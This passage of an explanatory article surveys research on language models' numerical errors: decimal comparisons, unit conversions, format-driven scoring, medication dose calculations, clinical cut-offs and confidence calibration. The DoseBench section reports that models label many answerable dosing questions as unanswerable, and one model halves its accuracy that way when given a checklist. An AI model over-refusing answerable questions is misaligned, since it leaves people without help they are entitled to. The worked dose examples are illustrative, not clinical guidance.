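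Similar errors appeared in GPT-5's calculations when OpenAI released it in August 2025. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that a chat version of GPT-5 solved 5.9 = x + 5.11 about 45 per cent of the time when the prompt was on one line, and about 10 per cent when the same text was on three. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar test in Microsoft 365, in which one mode of GPT-5 answered −0.21 to 10.9 = x + 10.11. The right answer is 0.79, exactly 1 higher. The model may have worked out the digits after the point correctly but treated 10.11 as larger than 10.9, which would make the answer negative. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* mentions user reports of other simple problems that GPT-5 got wrong and earlier models had solved.

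These reports of a few prompts from 2025 show that a leading model of that year could still make the error, but not how often, and they don't cover the models of late 2026. They also show why a correct answer to the famous question is weak evidence that a model compares decimals reliably. Developers may have trained models on that example, and a line break or the word "version" can change the result. Another user in the forum thread got the right answer by telling the model to write all numbers with the same number of decimal places, so it calculated 5.90 − 5.11.

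### 110 cm or 1.2 m?

A unit changes the size of a quantity much as an exponent does, since 110 cm is 110 × 10⁻² m. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki and colleagues asked seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters which of two lengths or masses was larger. The models had to answer immediately. For each pair, the researchers calculated a margin:

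margin = log(first numeral / second numeral) + log(first unit / second unit)

The logarithms have base 10, so a margin of 1 means that the first quantity is ten times as large, and a negative margin means that the second is larger. The first term is the cue from the numerals and the second is the cue from the units. Here are three examples:

| Pair | Cue from the numerals | Cue from the units | Margin | Larger quantity |
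|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m and 2 cm | +0.18 | +2 | +2.18 | 3 m |
| 110 cm and 1.2 m | +1.96 | −2 | −0.04 | 1.2 m |
| 130 cm and 1.2 m | +2.03 | −2 | +0.03 | 130 cm |

A model can tell that 3 m is longer than 2 cm from either the numeral or the unit, because 3 m has the larger of each. With 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger numeral comes with the smaller unit. The two differences almost cancel, so the model has to weigh them precisely to find that 1.2 m is 9 per cent longer.

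The models were accurate when the margin was large, but much less so as it approached zero. They also tended to do worse when one quantity was metric and the other imperial. The drop near zero resembles the human distance effect, and a model that converted both quantities to a common scale with some noise would show the same pattern. But if two metric lengths have different units and the cues agree, one length must be more than ten times the other. The cues therefore conflict in every close pair of this kind, and accuracy alone can't show whether the closeness or the conflict causes the errors.

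To separate the two, Sasaki and colleagues fitted linear regressions to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other. Each regression used different information about the pairs and was tested on new ones. The table gives the percentage of variation in preference that each regression explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close pairs have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so their quantities are within a factor of about 1.6 of each other.

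| Information in the regression | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 69.0 | 2.2 |
| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 69.2 | 3.5 |
| Exact cues from the numerals and the units | 71.2 | 6.3 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7 | 76.3 |

On close pairs, the exact margin explains almost none of the model's preference, while the directions of the two cues, which side has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit, explain about three quarters. In both 110 cm versus 1.2 m and 130 cm versus 1.2 m, the larger numeral is on the left and the larger unit is on the right, so a model that used only those directions would give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

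The researchers also tested the cues by intervention. They searched the hidden states for directions that matched the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units, then replaced the values along those directions with values from other questions. This changed the model's answer as predicted more often than the same intervention using the two quantities on a common scale. The common-scale intervention still did better than chance, so the model seems to represent that scale to some extent. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, the first position where the model has received both quantities in full.

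These tests can't rule out every other explanation, and they apply only to models that answer immediately. Their results are consistent with Cacioli's finding that two small models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances in mixed units. Writing out a conversion first makes the task easier, because the model then only has to compare numbers in the same unit.

Accuracy on easy pairs is a poor guide to whether such a comparison can be trusted, because a model can do well at comparing kilometres with millimetres without converting anything. Comparing 1,200 mg with 1 g is one of the hard cases, because the margin is 0.08 and the cues conflict.

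### Right answers in the wrong format

Researchers can also mistake a difference in format for a numerical error. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) generated 3,600 word problems with exact answers and rewrote their quantities in equivalent forms, such as 1/2 for 0.5 or 200 cm for 2 m. Five open systems answered 8,600 prompts in total, each of which asked for a final line with a number and a unit.

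Atta-Duncan marked the answers first with a strict program and then with an audit. The strict program accepted 1.494e4 litres but rejected 1.494 × 10⁴ litres, although the prompt didn't tell the models to avoid that form. The audit converted such answers to the accepted notation, removed bold type and ignored differences in capital letters, then ran the strict program again. The table gives the percentage of answers each method counted as correct, with 1,000 problems in each column.

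| System | Scientific notation, strict | Scientific notation, audited | Changed units, audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, stored at 4 bits | 14.5 | 90.2 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, stored at 8 bits | 22.6 | 88.6 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7 | 98.8 | 97.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5 | 99.6 | 69.9 |

When GPT-OSS-20B added numbers in scientific notation, the audit found the right value in 971 of its 1,000 answers that strict scoring had marked wrong. The larger Qwen model still scores lower than the others, mostly because many of its replies reached the length limit before they were finished. More than 98 per cent of its completed replies were right.

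In their study of regional number formats, Reddy and colleagues similarly distinguish wrong results from correct results written in the wrong format. A very low score on a numerical test may therefore be due more to the marking than to the model's ability. The format still matters, because a program that expects 1.494e4 may be unable to read anything else. But developers can fix this mismatch between programs without improving the model's arithmetic.

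### Wrong amounts in the right format

The audit made no difference to Mistral Small 4's answers to problems with changed units. The model got 98.0 per cent of these problems right in their original form but only 69.9 per cent after the units were changed. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000.

In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the question asks for the total length in metres. Mistral correctly calculated 3630 centimetres, but then answered 3630 metres instead of 36.3. The other errors also fit this pattern of keeping the number for the smaller unit and attaching the name of the larger one, but the answers alone can't show what happened inside the model.

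The errors were concentrated in two kinds of problem. Mistral got only 44.3 per cent right when multiplying a length, as with the boards, and 61.0 per cent when finding a fraction of a container's capacity, compared with 98.0 per cent when adding volumes and 93.5 per cent when finding a difference between distances. A single error rate for unit conversion would therefore be misleading, even for this one model.

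Mistral may have skipped the conversion. Half of its replies to these problems had 11 tokens or fewer, while the Qwen models had medians between 168 and 205. All of these models had their reasoning mode off, but the Qwen models evidently wrote out some working anyway. Atta-Duncan didn't test whether Mistral would do better with longer replies. On problems with fractions, Mistral's replies had a median of 109 tokens, and it still got 12.6 per cent of the problems wrong.

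This kind of answer is more dangerous than one rejected for its format. The multiplication is correct and the final line has the required form, so checking either one wouldn't catch the error. But the size is wrong by at least as much as in a tenfold dosing error. A reader might notice that 11 boards can't stretch for 3.6 kilometres, but would have no such clue if the quantity were unfamiliar.

Testing each problem in only one form also hides these failures. The five systems got 96.9 to 99.6 per cent of the original problems right. When Atta-Duncan counted only the problems that a system got right in every version, the range was 84.8 to 98.1 per cent, with Mistral the lowest.

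Large-number words can cause the same kind of error in translation. Chinese groups the digits of large numbers in fours rather than threes and has a single word, *yi*, for 100 million, so 1,000 *yi* is 100 billion. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B translated 1,000 *yi* as 10 billion. Llama-3.1-405B translated that amount correctly but turned 350 billion into 3.5 trillion in the same sentence. On average, nine older open models translated 78 per cent of such large numbers correctly from Chinese into English, compared with 99 per cent of decimals.

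Larger and newer models handle units better, but they can still make mistakes when a unit changes partway through a solution. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, asked 13 models to finish correct partial solutions to school-level problems, then changed the unit in those partial solutions. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the question asks for the total in hours. The original partial solution reaches 240 minutes, and the changed one reaches the equivalent 14,400 seconds.

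Average accuracy fell from 94.8 to 86.2 per cent when the researchers changed the unit. Ministral 3B, the weakest model, fell from 83 to 50 per cent, GPT 5.2 from 99 to 91, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 100 to 98. Each model was tested on only 100 problems of this kind, and the fall was statistically clear only for Ministral 3B. When the researchers inserted a wrong calculation instead, the average fall was larger, at 18 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. Models often rechecked a wrong calculation, but they frequently continued with a changed unit without comment. For example, GPT-4o-mini answered "9,600 seconds" to a question that asked for minutes.

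Some of these apparent errors may again come from the marking, because many of the questions didn't specify a unit. If the problem about Larry had asked only how long he jogs in total, 14,400 seconds would be correct, but it would be marked wrong if the expected answer were the number 4. The average drop therefore probably reflects both real mistakes and correct amounts in an unexpected unit, and the published scores don't separate them.

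## Doses and cut-off values

Calculating a dose requires reading numbers, converting units, multiplying and comparing, the same operations as working out the total length of some boards in metres. It also requires choosing the right rule for the drug and the patient, and a model that is good with numbers can still choose the wrong rule.

### One dose, step by step

Doctors calculate many children's doses from body weight. *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin* compares doses of 18 mg and 20 mg per kilogram for phenytoin, a drug that treats prolonged seizures. In an invented example, which is not dosing advice, a child weighs 41 lb, and the hospital uses 20 mg/kg, caps the dose at 2,000 mg and stocks the drug as a 50 mg/mL solution.

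| Step | Correct working | Possible error | Effect on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weight | 41 lb, from today's note | Taking 34 lb from last year's note | 308 mg, 17 per cent too low |
| Convert the units | 41 lb = 18.6 kg | Treating 41 as kilograms | 820 mg, 2.2 times too high |
| Choose the rule | 20 mg/kg | Using 18 mg/kg | 335 mg, 10 per cent too low |
| Multiply | 18.6 × 20 = 372 mg | Misplacing the decimal point | 3,720 mg, ten times too high |
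| Compare with the maximum | 372 mg is below 2,000 mg | Skipping the comparison | None here, but 3,720 mg would get through |
| Round to a measurable amount | 372 ÷ 50 = 7.44 mL, so 7.4 mL | Rounding to 7 mL | 350 mg, 6 per cent too low |

The maximum would stop the 3,720 mg dose but not the 820 mg dose, which is more than twice what the child needs. Using 18 mg/kg is an error only because this hospital chose the other rule.

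The last step can also go wrong by a factor of ten, because many drugs come in several strengths. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the example of adrenaline during resuscitation. Children receive 0.01 mL/kg of a 1:1,000 solution into a muscle or 0.1 mL/kg of a 1:10,000 solution into a vein. Both deliver 0.01 mg/kg. Giving the larger volume of the stronger solution delivers ten times the intended dose, even though both numbers appear in the instructions.

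### Marking each step

Nursing teachers already look for errors in dose calculations step by step. In *Where do nursing students make mistakes when calculating drug doses?* (2022), Wennberg-Capellades, Fuster-Linares and colleagues checked students' exam papers against 23 categories of calculation or step. Researchers testing language models have mostly checked the final answer.

The best-known test is MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 1,000 patient descriptions with questions based on 55 calculators that clinicians use. Many of the answers are risk scores or estimates of organ function rather than doses, but calculating them involves similar steps. Under the official marking rules for equation-based results, any answer within 5 per cent of the correct one counts as right, regardless of the working.

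Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed 108 faulty or outdated questions and marked the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. When an answer had to pass all four checks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 per cent. Some of the fall may come from a stricter rounding rule, because an answer with two decimal places now had to be within 0.005. Other language models did the marking, and on a sample of 46 questions they agreed with medical experts on 90 per cent of the formulas but only 78 per cent of the extracted values.

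In tests of this kind, models most often fail because they don't know the formula. Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, gave models 709 calculation tasks in Chinese and sorted the errors into four types: wrong knowledge of a formula or rule, wrong values from the patient's record, wrong arithmetic, and other errors, including those in unit conversion and answer format. Most errors by models without special training were of the first type. The best of these models, Qwen3-235B-A22B, got 31.1 per cent of the tasks right. Training on automatically marked problems raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 25.4 to 40.8 per cent.

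### Supplying the formula or a calculator

Supplying the formula should help a model that doesn't know it, and running code should help a model that fails at arithmetic. Wang and colleagues tried both with Llama-3.1-8B on the 940 questions that remained after their clean-up. The table gives the number of errors of each type, and one answer could contain several.

| Type of error | No help | Code only | Formula only | Both |
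|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Wrong value from the notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Clinical misinterpretation | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Code alone removed 79 per cent of the arithmetic errors, so these are the errors that most clearly come from how the model handles numbers. But the researchers didn't examine hidden states, so they can't tell whether a wrong result came from the tokens, a missed carry or something else.

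Code reduced unit errors by only 11 per cent, while the formula reduced them by almost half. Many may therefore have come from not knowing which unit the formula required, rather than from converting badly. With both kinds of help, the most common errors were taking the wrong value from the notes and misjudging what a finding meant, such as counting a trace of fluid in the abdomen as none, and better arithmetic would not prevent these.

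The formula produced the largest gain for a stronger model too. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the relevant formula or scoring rules to each question for GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Its accuracy on 1,100 questions rose from 51.9 to 81.5 per cent. When it was also given some guidance on how to work through the problem, it still got 198 wrong. GPT-5.2, using search, tools and its highest reasoning setting, solved 140 of those. Krohn-Grimberghe judged 29 of the other 58 to be probable model errors, 19 to be faults in the benchmark and 10 unclear.

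From this, Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that GPT-5.2 would score between 94.7 and 97.4 per cent on the whole test. GPT-5.2 never attempted the questions that GLM-4.6V had solved, and the estimate assumes that it would solve them all. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the test's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to finding the right values in the notes. The share for arithmetic may be too low, because GLM-4.6V could run Python during the test.

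The same audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. For example, one calculator converted fentanyl patch doses to equivalent morphine doses using a factor of 0.13, where US guidance from 2022 gives 2.4. Because of a misspelt word, another that scores patients' coexisting illnesses gave no points for liver disease. Some models have therefore lost marks for correct answers.

### Why cut-offs are unforgiving

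An error too small to matter in most calculations can reverse a decision when the value is close to a cut-off. Suppose a drug is unsuitable for patients whose kidney function is below 30 mL per minute. If a patient's true value is 31, an answer of 29.5 is within MedCalc-Bench's 5 per cent tolerance and counts as correct, but it would rule out the drug.

A simple formula shows how quickly the risk grows. Let x be the true value and t the cut-off, and suppose that a model judges the value only approximately, so that its reading is x multiplied by a random factor. If the logarithm of that factor follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, then

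P(wrong side) = Q(|ln(x/t)| / σ)

Here Q is the upper tail of the normal distribution, as in the formula for wrong carries. The distance between the value and the cut-off is ln(x/t), and the reading falls on the wrong side when noise shifts it towards the cut-off by more than that distance.

The table gives the probability of a wrong decision, in per cent, at two noise levels. A σ of 0.26 corresponds to the Mistral-7B probe's median error of about 19 per cent on scientific papers, and a σ of 0.034 to its median error of about 2.3 per cent on artificial questions.

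| Value above the cut-off by | σ = 0.26 | σ = 0.034 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 48 | 38 |
| 5 per cent | 43 | 8 |
| 10 per cent | 36 | 0.3 |
| 20 per cent | 24 | Almost 0 |
| 50 per cent | 6 | Almost 0 |
| 100 per cent | 0.4 | Almost 0 |

With the larger noise, a model would judge a dose of 1,200 mg to be below a limit of 1 g about a quarter of the time, but would almost never make that mistake with 2,000 mg. Even with the smaller noise, it would misjudge a value 1 per cent above the cut-off nearly half the time.

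These figures are illustrative, not measured from any model's decisions. They assume log-normal, unbiased noise and a model that relies only on an approximate sense of size. Models can also use the digits, which is why even small ones can compare numbers in the same notation without error. When the units differ, some models make systematic rather than random errors because they follow simple rules about numerals and units, so the true error rate near a cut-off could be higher or lower than the formula gives.

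The formula depends only on the ratio of the value to the cut-off, so an error in the cut-off matters as much as an error of the same proportion in the value. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, includes a point for a high level of urea nitrogen in the blood. Krohn-Grimberghe found that the benchmark's code gave the point above 19 mg/dL instead of above 20. A patient at exactly 20 would wrongly get the point, even if the program compared the numbers correctly.

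How much a reversed decision matters depends on what the cut-off is for. A dose 1 per cent over a daily limit is hardly more dangerous than one 1 per cent under it, because the risk rises gradually. But an equally small difference can determine whether an alarm sounds or a patient qualifies for a treatment.

### Can I take another dose?

When people ask a chatbot whether they can take more of a painkiller, they are asking about a cut-off. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoseBench, a set of 230 such questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people classified each question using the limits on US product labels. The right answer was yes for 74 questions and no for 114. The other 42 could not be answered because they lacked essential information or needed a clinician's judgment.

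Eight models answered each question five times, and the researchers scored each model's most common answer. Accuracy ranged from 44.8 to 62.2 per cent, while always answering no would have scored 49.6. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 60.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0 | 14.0 | 57.1 |
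| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3 | 48.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8 | 14.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2 | 22.8 | 69.0 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra rejected 48.2 per cent of the prohibited doses and approved 14.9 per cent. It must have called most of the others unanswerable, which is safer than approving them but leaves the person without an answer.

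The arithmetic in these questions is easy, and at least some of the failures have other causes. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total came to 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum. The sum and the daily limit were correct, but the model did not apply the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

Some of the approvals may also reflect disagreement about which limit applies. The label for Extra Strength Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, sets a daily maximum of 3,000 mg, and DoseBench uses such product limits even though the general maximum is higher. If a model approved 3,500 mg of this product in a day, the dose would exceed the label's limit but not the general one.

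All eight models were more accurate when given the label information, but the best, GPT-5.6-terra, still reached only 67.0 per cent. Six of the eight became worse at recognising unanswerable questions, perhaps because having the limits made the questions look complete. Giving models a checklist of strength, timing, earlier doses and missing information to consider had the opposite effect. With it, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy halved to 30.9 per cent because it called so many questions unanswerable.

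GPT-5.6-terra is the newest model in any of the dose studies cited here, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

### The same patient, eleven times the dose

GPT-5.6-terra at least gave the same decision in most of its repeated answers, but chatbots have been much less consistent when they have to propose a dose themselves. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from July to September 2025 in which six investigators asked the free versions of six assistants about antibiotic doses for three invented patients with kidney failure. On average, the assistants' answers matched the doses that the researchers had derived from the medical literature 63 per cent of the time, ranging from 28 per cent for Gemini to 94 per cent for OpenEvidence, an assistant designed for clinicians.

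Each investigator also asked one assistant the same questions three times. The highest recommended daily dose was up to eleven times the lowest. Experts may reasonably disagree about doses for such patients because the evidence is limited, but not by that much. For one of the three patients, a two-year-old weighing 10 kg, the researchers' own range was 80 to 120 mg/kg a day.

Claude's answer for this child contained a tenfold error. It recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day as a continuous infusion, and stated that this was 13 to 17 mg/kg an hour. The correct conversion is

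320 ÷ (10 × 24) = 1.3 mg/kg an hour

and 1.7 for the upper figure. The daily dose was also wrong, at less than half of what the researchers considered right. A nurse who followed the daily figure would give too little, while one who set the pump by the hourly figure would give 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day instead of the 800 to 1,200 mg that the researchers recommended.

The conversion error is a calculation mistake. The low daily dose is harder to classify, because Claude calculated the child's drug clearance correctly but didn't explain how it got from there to the dose. Correct equations earlier in the answer could make both errors harder to notice.

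### Right numbers, wrong advice

A model reviewing patients' records can also handle every number correctly and still give bad advice. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave records from England's National Health Service to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model looked for problems with each patient's medicines and suggested what to do about them. An experienced clinician then judged its output for 277 patients.

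The model noticed that something was wrong in all 206 patients who had a problem, and correctly found nothing to change in 59 of the 71 who didn't. But it identified every problem and recommended the right action, or correctly recommended none, in only 46.9 per cent of patients. The researchers found 178 separate failures. Only 25 were factual errors, such as misstating what a medicine contained. The other 153 were failures of context:

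- In 51, the model acted too confidently when it should have looked for more information or consulted a specialist.
- In 49, it applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. For a frail 80-year-old, it recommended restarting every heart medicine that she had stopped nine months before.
- In 30, it misunderstood how British healthcare works.
- In 23, it chose a sensible goal but an unsafe way to reach it, such as stopping a drug at once when the dose should come down gradually.

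One patient took two ramipril tablets, of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, because the intended dose was 3.75 mg and no single tablet contains that amount. The model treated them as an accidental duplicate and advised stopping the smaller one. A model could add the two strengths correctly and still make this mistake if it hadn't learned why doctors prescribe two tablets of the same drug.

Wrong cut-offs were a small part of the total. In 11 patients, the model applied a threshold, but its value contradicted British guidelines. This error is closer to a failure of recall than of comparison, and looking up the guideline could correct it.

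The researchers estimate that 92 per cent of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One could have caused severe harm. The results depend on a single clinician, who saw the model's output before judging each case. The researchers' analysis suggests that seeing the output first inflated the clinician's agreement with the model by at least 7.9 percentage points. The records also contained no free-text notes, where doctors often explain their decisions, but their absence can't fully explain the failures because the clinician worked from the same records.

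Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication choices, gives examples in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored an allergy or a current medicine that the record plainly stated. In others, they failed to recognize impaired kidney function from laboratory values, and so didn't adjust the prescription. In the kidney examples, a model may read the value correctly but not compare it with the relevant cut-off.

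### How often people get doses wrong

Clinicians make the same kinds of errors. Tenfold errors are a particular danger for children, whose doses vary so much with weight that a wrong one may not look unusual. *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales*, by Tse and Tuthill, used a national reporting system to study them. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes*, the two-year study found 4.6 such errors per 100,000 children a year, and almost a quarter of them caused moderate or severe harm. The rate is per child, not per prescription, and includes only errors that someone noticed and reported.

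Studies that check every order find far more errors, most of them presumably smaller:

| Setting | Orders checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Children with leukaemia, one hospital in Mexico | 1,762 | Wrong dose in 15.3 per cent |
| Children's wards, one hospital in Saudi Arabia | 2,380 | 56 errors of all kinds per 100 orders; dose errors the most common, at 22.1 per cent |

The Mexican figures come from *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, where doses were too low in 8.6 per cent of orders and too high in 6.6 per cent. About 95 per cent of the wrong doses passed through the later stages of the process uncorrected. The Saudi figures come from *Medication prescribing errors in a pediatric inpatient tertiary care setting* (Al-Jeraisy, Alanazi and Abolfotouh, 2011). A review, *Medication Errors in Pediatrics*, reports that 5 to 27 per cent of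 children's medication orders involve an error at some stage from prescribing to administration.

Measuring a dose at home is harder still. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) cites a 2016 study in which caregivers had a dosing-error rate of 84.4 per cent. The odds of an error were 4.6 times as high with teaspoons as with millilitres.

These rates are not directly comparable with the models' scores, because hospital studies count errors among ordinary orders, whereas test designers choose questions that are likely to cause trouble. Studies also differ on how large an error has to be. MedCalc-Bench allows 5 per cent, and the phenytoin study, which tested students and doctors with and without a calculator, counted only errors above 10 per cent. A dose 8 per cent too low would therefore count as an error in MedCalc-Bench but not in the phenytoin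 study. *Use of Pediatric Injectable Medicines Guidelines and Associated Medication Administration Errors*, which observed 15 hospital teams in simulated emergencies, classed an error as large if the dose or rate was more than 25 per cent outside the recommended range.

The most direct comparison is *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025), which tested 27 hospital pharmacists in China and 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 100 questions about prescriptions. On questions with a single correct option, the most senior pharmacists averaged 90.2 per cent and Grok-4, the best model, scored 94.1 per cent. On questions that required finding the problem and explaining it in a short written answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.43 out of 1 and the most senior pharmacists scored 0.32.

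Unsuitable doses were one of 14 types of prescription error in the test, so a high overall score doesn't show that a model calculates doses well. The pharmacists also had two hours and no reference books, but at work they can look up a limit, use a calculator or call the doctor who wrote the prescription.

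## Probabilities, confidence and risk estimates

When a language model puts the chance of a side effect at 15 per cent, there is usually no calculation to check. The model may have learned a published rate or arrived at the figure some other way, and the reply looks the same in both cases. A single outcome can't show whether the estimate was right, because an event with a 15 per cent chance still happens about one time in seven. The model also generates the number as text, so habits of writing can influence it as well as evidence.

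### Stated probability, token probability and frequency

If someone asks a model how likely a fair coin is to land heads, the number it writes is its stated probability. If they ask it to flip a coin instead, the model assigns a token probability to the word "heads". Either can differ from the frequency, which is how often real coins land heads.

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin and roll a die, five times with the word "fair" in the prompt and five times without. Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a token probability of about 0.999, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. It gave "4" a token probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair, compared with 0.17 for a fair die. Even a model that states a coin's odds correctly could therefore be useless for simulating flips.

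Token probability also differs from the chance that an answer is right. Once a model has written out its reasoning, that reasoning largely determines the final answer, so the answer's tokens can have probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning contains a mistake. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found this in open models solving mathematical problems, and got better estimates by averaging over all the tokens in the reply.

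The opposite problem arises when a question has several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compared questions with one correct answer and questions with six. Llama-3.1-70B got 48.0 per cent of the single-answer questions right and 61.7 per cent of the six-answer questions. But a common measure of confidence, the agreement between repeated replies, fell from 51.3 to 35.9 per cent, because the model switched between correct answers. Its stated confidence, the probability it gave that its answer was right, hardly changed (94.8 and 92.3 per cent) and was far too high both times.

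### A preference for multiples of five

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and its three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 per cent of its replies. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68 per cent of cases, but only 79 per cent of those answers were right.

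For two open models, the researchers also looked at the five most probable tokens at the point where the model writes its rating. On a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five held 92.4 per cent of the probability in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1 per cent in Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 20, the figures fell to 67.3 and 69.8 per cent. Multiples of five are about as common on the short scale (5 of 21 numbers) as on the long one (21 of 101), so a shortage of them on the short scale can't explain the fall. A more likely reason is that each point on the short scale is worth five percentage points, so a model can express its usual ratings without multiples of five, such as 19 for 95 per cent and 18 for 90.

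The short scale also made the ratings slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a measure of this where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89.

Models favour round numbers even on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77 per cent of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five, although a number such as 70 has no special meaning there. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings well outside the range in 21 per cent of cases.

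Dai and Wang attribute the preference for round numbers to how often such numbers occur in training text. In support, they report that the token probabilities of multiples of five correlate strongly with how often the models write them (0.93 and 0.91). This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates its rating from those same probabilities. Models may also have learned the human convention of giving estimates in round numbers.

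The tokens that a model considers but doesn't write contain finer information. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, used it to refine the ratings of Qwen3-32B, which writes each digit as a separate token. They replaced each digit with its average, weighted by token probability:

estimate = 10 × average tens digit + average units digit

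Suppose the model writes 95. If the tens digit had a probability of 0.8 of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, its average is 8.8. If the units digit had a probability of 0.9 of being 5 and 0.1 of being 0, its average is 4.5. The estimate is then 10 × 8.8 + 4.5 = 92.5.

Across four datasets, this increased the number of distinct ratings from at most 12 to between 630 and 2,227. The extra detail helps users decide which answers to discard. On one dataset, a user who needed 98 per cent accuracy had to discard 39.7 per cent of the answers using the written ratings, but only 28.1 per cent using the finer estimates.

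The finer estimates were, on average, about as far from the truth as the original ones. The calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 23.5 percentage points before the refinement and 23.4 after. The formula can also mislead, because it treats the two digits as independent. If a model were equally likely to write 89 or 90, the formula would give 94 when it wrote 89 and 85 when it wrote 90. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this as an approximation because commercial services report token probabilities only for the text the model wrote.

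### How well calibrated are forecasts?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events that it rates at 20 per cent happen 20 per cent of the time. To measure accuracy as well, researchers use the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

According to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), the best models of 2024 scored between 0.122 and 0.136 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting real events in which lower scores are better. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096. By July 2025, the models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) did better than a human crowd but worse than a group of experts. They were usually overconfident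 about events they considered likely, but reasonably well calibrated when they gave an event less than a 10 per cent chance. The wording of the prompt also affected their forecasts. When the researchers asked for the forecast as a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave about a 50 per cent chance to events that happened 80 per cent of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports weaker results. On 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183 (lower is better), compared with 0.084 for the combined forecast of the site's users. On the 414 questions that the study classes as clean, presumably because the models were less likely to have seen the outcome, they scored between 0.212 and 0.248, and two of them did hardly better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. All three models overestimated how likely events were, and averaging their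 forecasts wouldn't remove this shared error.

Football forecasts showed no such bias. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the average probabilities that seven models gave for a win, draw or loss broadly matched the results. This may be because results and betting odds from thousands of earlier matches give the models good starting values, which most questions about politics or technology lack.

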